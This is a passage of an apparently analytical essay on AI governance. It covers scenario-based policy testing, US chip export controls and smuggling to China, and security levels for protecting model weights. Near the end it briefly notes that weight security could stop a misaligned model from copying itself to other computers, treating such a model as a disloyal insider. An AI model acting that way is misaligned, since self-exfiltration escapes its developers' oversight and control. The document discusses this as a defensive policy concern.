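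Sullivan and Feldman chose their worlds before considering any policy, whereas scenario discovery starts with a policy and identifies the few uncertainties on which the policy's success depends.

### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

Around 2000, Robalino and Lempert used the method to ask whether a government that wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions should subsidize clean technology as well as tax carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both together, and neither. The tax and the subsidy changed over time according to rules. For example, the tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market.

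Robalino and Lempert's model simulated producers who choose among energy technologies and learn from one another how well each one works. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of solar power and the damage from climate change. They kept only futures in which the model reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, then selected 1,611 of these that were as varied as possible. Across the selected futures, emissions in the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

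The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination had only a small regret where the tax alone was better, while the tax alone had a large regret where the combination was better. Robalino and Lempert then used a program to search for a future that would overturn this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

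An official can use their result to see what she would have to believe in order to leave out the subsidy, but not to determine how much damage climate change will do. The study did not examine how one legislature could make later ones follow the rules, which would also be a problem for an adaptive AI policy.

### Plans with switching points

A related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, focuses on when to change course. Haasnoot and colleagues described it in 2013, and it has influenced Dutch flood planning. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure will stop meeting its goal, such as the sea level at which a barrier no longer protects the land behind it. They then map the measures that could replace it and mark any that an earlier choice has ruled out. They monitor signposts to see how close the switching point is, and set the trigger early enough to get the replacement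 ready.

For example, suppose a government relies on its leading developer to test each system for six months, which is safe only while the lead is at least six months. It plans to replace this policy with an agreement with rivals, which takes a year to negotiate. If the lead shrinks by one month every three months, negotiations must begin when the lead is ten months. If it shrinks by one month every month, they must begin at eighteen months, so a country with a one-year lead is already too late. Setting a trigger therefore requires an assumption about how fast conditions will change, even in a plan meant to work without a forecast.

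Existing AI rules seldom have triggers of this kind. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) looked at four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four provide for revision, but none specifies what information should prompt it. Kolt and his coauthors consider this only partly a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency.

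### Proposals and first studies for AI

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who work on AI risk, proposes a shared computer model of AI governance that would generate tens of thousands of possible futures. Policy organizations could adapt it to test their own plans, or hire a consultancy to do it. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI. In one example, China blockades Taiwan, and the best response depends on whether the chip factories survive, what the United States has stockpiled and whether the Dutch government will restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The author warns that governments keep much of the relevant intelligence secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act.

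*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Isaak Mengesha, March 2026) proposes a way to test crisis plans without computer simulation. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry, a library of possible AI crises and plans for responding to them. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file if–then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and participants would rehearse them. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in such preparation if it is voluntary, because they would bear most of the cost while everyone shared the benefit.

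The registry would be most valuable in a fast takeoff, when nobody has time to work out who does what. In a slow one, the participants could make many of the same arrangements later. Rivals who had read the filed plans would still know them after a government closed the registry, which is one reason Mengesha would allow restricted access to the filings. Bonds also make it expensive for a company to change its plans, even when it has good reason to. Mengesha warns that companies may file plans they don't intend to carry out, and that officials may mistake a full registry for readiness.

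No published study seems to have taken an AI strategy through the whole cycle of Robust Decision Making. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply its principles using ratings assigned by hand. They collected 28 crisis scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biology or computer security. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. Most of the decision rules they tried gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed AI systems.

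Some of the agreement between rules is built in, because they all use the same team's ratings and require a capability to be at least moderately effective. Mengesha and colleagues themselves treat the ranking as tentative. If the agreement did hold up, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. More worryingly, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. If that is right, a government that funds half of a preparedness list may get much less than half of the protection.

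Their scenarios do not vary the lead or the offense–defense balance directly. The closest variable to takeoff speed is whether AI has begun to improve itself, and it varies only for loss of control.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) comes closer to a stress test by computer. It considers how to divide computing power among research, safety work and customers when nobody yet knows how productive safety work will be. The paper searches nearly 12,000 fixed divisions and calculates the worst regret of each across 13 sets of assumptions. It also compares takeoffs of 18 and 36 months. But all 13 sets use the same basic equations for how dangerous AI is, so the results are of limited use to anyone who disputes them.

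Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, varied policies much more than futures. They considered 31 possible measures against AI-driven political manipulation, which can be combined in about two billion ways. A language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a model matched to ordinary people's ratings scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed in the rewritten stories. A search program then looked for combinations that scored well after allowing for cost and popularity. This method may help officials choose which measures to study further, but three stories are too few to find the conditions under which a policy fails, and the scores measure only perceived harm.

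### Problems in applying the method to AI

Robalino and Lempert could discard any future in which their model failed to reproduce the past. Nobody can test a model of AI takeoff that way, because no takeoff has been completed. Climate researchers also have many models to compare. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 model structures from published work, derives the best policy for each, and ranks the policies by their largest regret across all 100. AI researchers have no such collection. Even for climate, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) suggests that planners allow for a "residual state" in which no existing model is correct.

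Analysts also choose which futures to include, and this choice can determine the result. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government used to prepare for emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that this skewed the list of capabilities produced from them. A simulation with thousands of futures can have the same bias. Suppose a policy works whenever takeoff lasts more than a year, and analysts consider takeoffs from one month to ten years. If they space the futures evenly by month, the policy succeeds in about 91 percent of them. If they space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one month to two counts as much as going from five years to ten, it succeeds in 48 percent. Both choices are defensible, and the one-year threshold is the same under either, so the threshold is a more useful result than either percentage, provided the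 model is right.

Unlike floods, opponents look for a policy's weaknesses. Suppose a policy fails in only 5 percent of simulated futures, all of them ones where a rival steals the leading model. A rival that notices this weakness will try to steal the model, so the real chance of failure may be far above 5 percent. Analysts can have the computer search for the rival's best response to each policy, but this requires knowing what the rival wants and can do. Human players may think of responses that no programmer included, but games with them are slow to run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) summarizes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise, far too few to map where a policy fails.

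If many organizations relied on one model, its errors would mislead all of them at once, whereas if they planned separately, one might be prepared by luck. The LessWrong author acknowledges this danger but thinks the benefits outweigh it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, favors using several models and having experts, officials and the public work through them together. Using several models helps only if they differ in their main assumptions, and even one is often too expensive to build.

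Supporters of Robust Decision Making reply that a model can be useful without predicting well. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to fight Argentina over the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the war with combat simulations. The modelers refused, saying that their simulations were for insight. The method's supporters think the skeptics should have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring.

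AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an insight gained from writing a scenario. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the project's staff realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash program to the story to develop this technology and changed their own policy priorities.

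This is good evidence that spelling out assumptions helps, but they did it in a story rather than a simulation. A simulation is worth the extra work when a policy's success depends on too many combinations of assumptions to write out, and when there are data on at least some of the causal links. One could probably build a useful model of how quickly hospitals install software repairs compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws. A model of whether to race China to superintelligence would mostly reproduce its authors' guesses.

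Officials may also ignore the results. According to *WhatIf* (2026), such tools have often had limited use because they don't match how experts reason. An agency whose simulation is useless has lost money and some specialists' time, but it can still choose any policy. The loss could be much greater if the agency waited for the results during a fast takeoff, or published an AI model's weights because that policy had succeeded in 95 percent of the simulated futures.

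## Chip export controls and other limits on computing power

Unlike most AI policies, limits on computing power have several years of results to study. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it changed the rules repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Researchers can therefore observe how a rival, smugglers and chipmakers respond, rather than having to assume their responses in a simulation.

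### Why governments can control chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and data centers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain why chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them. A few firms also dominate their production. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has one can copy it.

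Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. In one alleged smuggling case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Export controls require sellers to get a license before shipping chips to certain countries. The US limits depend heavily on how much arithmetic a chip can do, and manufacturers design chips to stay under them. Nvidia's H20, made for China, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its H200. But according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20's fast memory arguably made it better at running trained models than the nominally much stronger H100.

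Reporting thresholds help officials learn who is training the largest models without restricting anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. About 29,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days running at 40 percent of full speed.

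Location checks can use the time a signal takes to travel. Suppose a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and therefore not in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip.

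Hardware could also help enforce an agreement. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are training. Inspectors could compare these fingerprints with the developer's account to detect large undeclared training runs. Other researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless somebody renews a digital license, or that an operator can link together only in limited numbers. These ideas are much less mature than location checks.

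### Widening a lead or preparing for an agreement

A government can deny chips to a rival now to widen its own lead. It can also track chips and equip them for inspection, so that it could verify or enforce an agreement later.

Denying China chips helps most if very capable AI arrives within a few years, while American chips are still far ahead, and if a fast takeoff turns extra computing power into a large lead in capability. American developers must also use the lead for testing instead of racing one another. Sullivan and Feldman favor the tightest controls in a similar situation, which they call World One. In a slow takeoff, China might have ten or fifteen years to build the chips it cannot buy.

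Preparing for an agreement depends much less on such a guess. In the earlier example with invented scores, a joint slowdown scored better on average than pushing ahead only if the chance of a broken agreement was below about 31 percent. Inspections that cut that chance from 40 percent to 20 percent would therefore make the slowdown the better choice. If governments never reach an agreement, the preparations may still catch some smugglers, and the government loses at most what it spent on the preparations. This makes them closer to a hedge, though they are worth little against a rival that refuses to bargain.

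Preparing early matters because a country could use chips sold without an inspection mechanism for a secret project. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If this growth continues, nobody retires old chips, and every chip sold from today has the mechanism, chips with the mechanism would provide 60 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. A year's delay would leave 2.5 times as much computing power without the mechanism.

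The two uses also interfere with each other, because a ban that pushes Chinese developers onto domestic chips makes a later agreement harder to verify. Chips that China buys from Nvidia could contain a verification mechanism that both governments accept, but chips that China makes itself will contain one only if China agrees to install it.

### The H200 and the changing rules

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

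| Date | Change in US policy | China's legal access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips begin | Narrower |
| October 2023 | Commerce Department tightens and extends them | Narrower |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues worldwide licensing rules; its successor declines to enforce them | Little change |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a license | Narrower |
| July 2025 | Government lifts the H20 restrictions | Wider, until China restricts imports |
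| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption against H200 sales | Wider |
| November 2026 | New rule covers Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Narrower |

Under the H200 rule, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for China out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional data reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approvals covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

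Few of these chips reached mainland China. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November, less than 5 percent of the number approved. Another 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China.

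The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, which would be $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000 chips. Comparable chips cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of the revenue in that quarter. Whichever of these figures is right, China's import policy limited sales more than U.S. licenses did.

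### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) reached China illegally through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI's researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. If all of the alleged 300,000 had reached China, a 10 percent rate would imply a total of 3 million, and an 80 percent rate would imply 375,000.

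Epoch AI also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by how much each sells, which gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. This approach follows Grunewald and Fist's work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so the broad agreement among published estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. In separate trade statistics, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz attributes this discrepancy to possible smuggling.

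Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until late 2026. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia. In late 2025, Nvidia checked and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The dispute shows that a reliable count of chips has to be done by someone independent.

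The November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count as one. An operator could presumably still offer 700 H100s at each of many unlinked sites, which would be enough to run models for many customers but awkward for training a large model.

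### Location checks before Congress

Congress has not yet required location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. As drafted, it allows inspections, company attestations or location signals. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the defense bill would also include two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

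The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but Eastland reports that the company has since announced it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though a smuggler who controls the machine can defeat software more easily than a key built into the chip.

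The bill may also permit weak checks. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version allows "periodic" inspections and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day, and a year could be too long in a fast takeoff.

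### China's own chip industry

A common objection is that export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back, by guaranteeing it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Chinese firms had 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent, from about 95 percent in 2022.

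Market share is poor evidence of growth in China's chip industry, because a ban on foreign chips raises the domestic share even if domestic output never grows. If Nvidia sells 95 servers and Chinese firms sell 5, cutting Nvidia's sales to 7 raises the Chinese firms' share from 5 to 42 percent. Output is a better measure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the United States 6.89 million. David Feith cites these estimates in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He also writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

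These figures also weaken the argument for selling H200s to slow Huawei. Sales would slow Huawei only if it could make more chips than it can sell. If production is the bottleneck, as Feith's numbers suggest, Chinese developers would use both Huawei's chips and American ones.

The objection is stronger over a longer period. Money and engineers that go into chip factories today may produce little until the 2030s, and by then nobody will know how much of the effort the controls caused. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, but its refusal of most H200s suggests that it no longer wants to depend on American permission. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may delay the factories, but they also give China a reason to develop the equipment itself.

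### Efficiency gains and the life of a limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, and a limit allows only 1/*k* of what the capability needs today. The limit stops working after

*t* = *h* × log₂ *k* months.

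Estimates of *h* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of about 8 months for language models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found 16 months for image recognition. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of 6 months.

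Consider a model that today needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The November rule's threshold of about 750 chips is 39 times lower.

| Estimate | Halving time | Time until 750 chips could train an equally capable model in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| Amodei | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 3.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 6.2 years |
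| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 7.0 years |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a lead in computing power would last. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), calculates that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. With a halving time of 8 months, efficiency gains alone would let China match today's American models after 40 months. It would take 25 months if the halving time were 5 months, and 69 months if it were 14. China would need less time if it also acquired more chips or trained its models on the outputs of American ones.

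Supporters of compute limits have several replies. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown observe that the largest developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and will usually reach a dangerous capability first. Governments then have some time to prepare before others can copy it. This argument is good where defenders can use the time, but weaker where no affordable defense exists.

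Small developers may also gain less from efficiency improvements than the average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements measured in small experiments accounted for less than a hundredfold of it, and they attribute most of the rest to changes that help mainly in large training runs. If they are right, a developer kept small by limits on computing power will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

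Another reply is that running AI takes chips too. Even if a rival can train a capable model, a shortage of chips limits how many copies it can put to work on research or cyberattacks. This matters most in a fast takeoff, when AI systems do much of the research. But those systems would also look for efficiency gains. If the time it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given capability fell to one month, a 31-fold advantage would last five months.

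Regulators can lower a computing threshold as efficiency improves, but each reduction covers more companies and smaller data centers, until inspectors can no longer keep track of them. An agreement based on counting large clusters is therefore more useful if governments reach it soon. Governments that don't expect to need the power to halt AI development until the 2030s cannot rely on chip counts alone.

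### Costs and reversibility

Denying chips to China costs little while other customers are waiting for them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia expected no overall loss because of its backlog, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If AI progress slowed and demand fell, the lost sales would cost much more. China has also promised countermeasures, and the rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whose help the United States needs against smuggling.

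A government can lift a ban in a day, but the H200 episode shows that the buyer may not come back. The government cannot recall chips already sold, but if global capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, their share of the world's total will fall to a sixth of its original size after two years. In a slow takeoff, a mistaken sale therefore matters less over time, while a rival chip industry that grew up behind a ban may keep expanding. Selling would be the worse mistake in a fast takeoff, because those two years could decide the outcome.

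A president can also offer to relax export controls in talks about AI, but the AI Overwatch Act would rule out part of that offer for at least 18 months. The restriction might still help if Beijing had been waiting for Washington to give in.

Location checks leave more choices open, since a government can stop collecting the data at any time, but they may still damage trust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. If China suspects that American chips contain hidden controls, it has another reason to avoid them. An agreement would require a mechanism that both governments' engineers could take apart and test, and the governments would have to start designing it well before they needed it.

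## Protecting model weights from theft

Export controls make it harder for a rival to train an advanced model, but a rival that steals one can skip the research, data collection and training, and needs only enough chips to run it. The rival can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

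Strategists who disagree about whether to race or slow down often agree that developers should guard their weights better. Those who want to stay ahead worry that a single theft could erase the lead, and those who want to slow down worry that a model could be stolen while its developer pauses to test it. If the chance of theft is 5 percent a month, the chance over a six-month pause is about 26 percent. At 1 percent a month, it is about 6 percent. A developer that can't protect its weights therefore can't safely slow down, because a thief may use the model before the tests are finished.

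### Five levels of security

RAND's study drew on interviews with about 30 experts and introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long developers need to reach the top three levels.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Time needed |
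|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | No estimate |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | 2 to 3 years |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | At least 5 years, with government help |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies and specialists from government.

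SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. From SL4 up, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the system. This works because the weights of leading models are very large. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes would take 231 days, but the same connection could carry roughly 16,000 words of text every second. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would stop few thieves and seriously hamper legitimate work.

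The experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that adopts every measure on the SL5 list may therefore still be vulnerable.

Companies don't announce which level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some seemed to be much further behind. The lead times Gekker and colleagues gave in July 2026 suggest that SL4 was still years away for most developers. No developer is likely to have reached SL5 by late 2026, since the Task Force hopes only to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

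The agreement between these estimates is not independent confirmation, because Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Several of that paper's other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

### When better security is worth its cost

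A theft costs the developer its lead, so security is worth more when the lead is wide. Suppose better security cuts the chance of theft from 40 percent to 10 percent but slows the developer by one month. If theft reduces a lead of *L* months to zero, the expected lead is:

without the measures: 0.6*L*

with the measures: 0.9(*L* − 1)

The security measures raise the expected lead from 10.8 months to 15.3 for a developer with an 18-month lead, but lower it from 1.2 months to 0.9 for one with a two-month lead. They break even at a lead of three months. Expensive security may therefore do little to keep a developer ahead if rivals usually match a new model within a few months on their own.

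However, a terrorist group that could never train such a model gains as much from stealing it whether the developer's lead is narrow or wide. Preventing such thefts matters most when AI favors attackers. If AI favors defenders, the public has less to fear from a stolen model, and the developer may decide to publish the weights, which would make guarding copies of them pointless.

Thiergart gives another reason to invest in security when the lead is narrow. If two countries are nearly tied when AI begins to automate AI research, each has a strong incentive to sabotage the other, and a developer that loses even a few weeks might never catch up. Measures that prevent theft also make it harder to tamper with a model. They may also help stop a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, from copying itself to other computers. The draft standard treats such a model as a kind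 of disloyal insider, though it doesn't yet include measures specific to this threat.

Even perfect protection for the weights would not fully protect a lead, because a rival could still steal the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, and a limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of the weights for 231 days would let a few lines of code out immediately. A rival that stole only these insights would still have to train its own model, so it would catch up more slowly than if it had stolen the weights.

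SL3 comes closest to a no-regret action, because criminals and disloyal employees are a threat in every scenario and the measures take only about a year to implement. SL5 is more of a hedge. It costs much more, and it may do harm if the lead is narrow or peace depends on rivals' ability to sabotage each other.

### Costs, and who bears them

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, says full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. It proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could also serve as emergency storage for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

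The strictest measures also slow research. The draft standard requires each secure enclave that holds weights to be in a single facility, and it requires staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. Developers also employ many people who are not US citizens, and Thiergart considers government security clearances too slow for the industry. If SL5 proved unnecessary, a developer could relax the rules but not recover the lost time.

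As with crisis planning, companies left to themselves will probably spend too little on protecting model weights, since much of the benefit goes to others. Nevo points out that heavy spending on security also puts a company at a disadvantage against competitors that spend less. A cautious leader might fall behind a careless rival, whose less protected model would then be the most capable.

A common security standard helps protect model weights. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is 27 percent. Making one model impossible to steal would lower that chance to 19 percent, while halving the risk at all three companies would lower it to 14 percent. Gekker and colleagues suggest security requirements for every leading developer, with public money for measures that mainly protect national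 security.

### Outside checks and concentrated power

Secrecy can also hide a developer's mistakes. If only a few vetted employees can access a model on an isolated network, independent testers and regulators will struggle to examine it. Strict rules against leaks may also discourage employees from reporting dangerous practices.

Part of the solution is to let people use a model without letting them copy it. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends that authorized staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and a developer could give outside testers similar access. But a developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse, so a law or contract would have to guarantee that access.

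Rival governments have a harder version of the same problem, because each wants to inspect the other's data centers without revealing its own secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI inspectors that examine code inside a facility and report only whether it complies with an agreement. The paper calls these inspectors speculative, and both governments would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with them. Shavit's fingerprints of training runs would also protect secrets, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint.

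Strong security also helps whoever is ahead concentrate power. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if a country can still steal its rival's weights during a fast takeoff, neither may ever gain a decisive advantage, although a shortage of chips could hold one of them back.

Theft is nevertheless a poor safeguard against concentrated power. It spreads AI to whichever government or criminal group has the best hackers, and nobody can take it back. Laws that require a developer to share access, or that limit what it may do with its models, would distribute power more deliberately. But they must be in force before the developer becomes powerful enough to ignore them. If the laws come too late and the leading developer has bad intentions, strong security makes the outcome worse.

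### Security and deterrence by sabotage

Protecting model weights conflicts most directly with proposals that rely on sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to disable any rival project that seems about to give one country overwhelming power, and they want to preserve this threat because it discourages racing. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which the United States and the Soviet Union protected in 1972 with a treaty limiting missile defenses. They recommend similar understandings in which both sides agree not to fortify their data centers.

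Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers this arrangement to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue SL5. Weaker security would let other countries monitor a project. It might also let them stop the project with a cyberattack, which would make them less likely to use missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. One compromise is to stop at SL3 or SL4, which would keep out criminals while leaving the most capable states some chance of getting in. But a state that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also steal it. Another option is to guard the weights strictly but leave the buildings exposed. That would prevent most theft, but a rival determined to stop the project might then have to attack openly.

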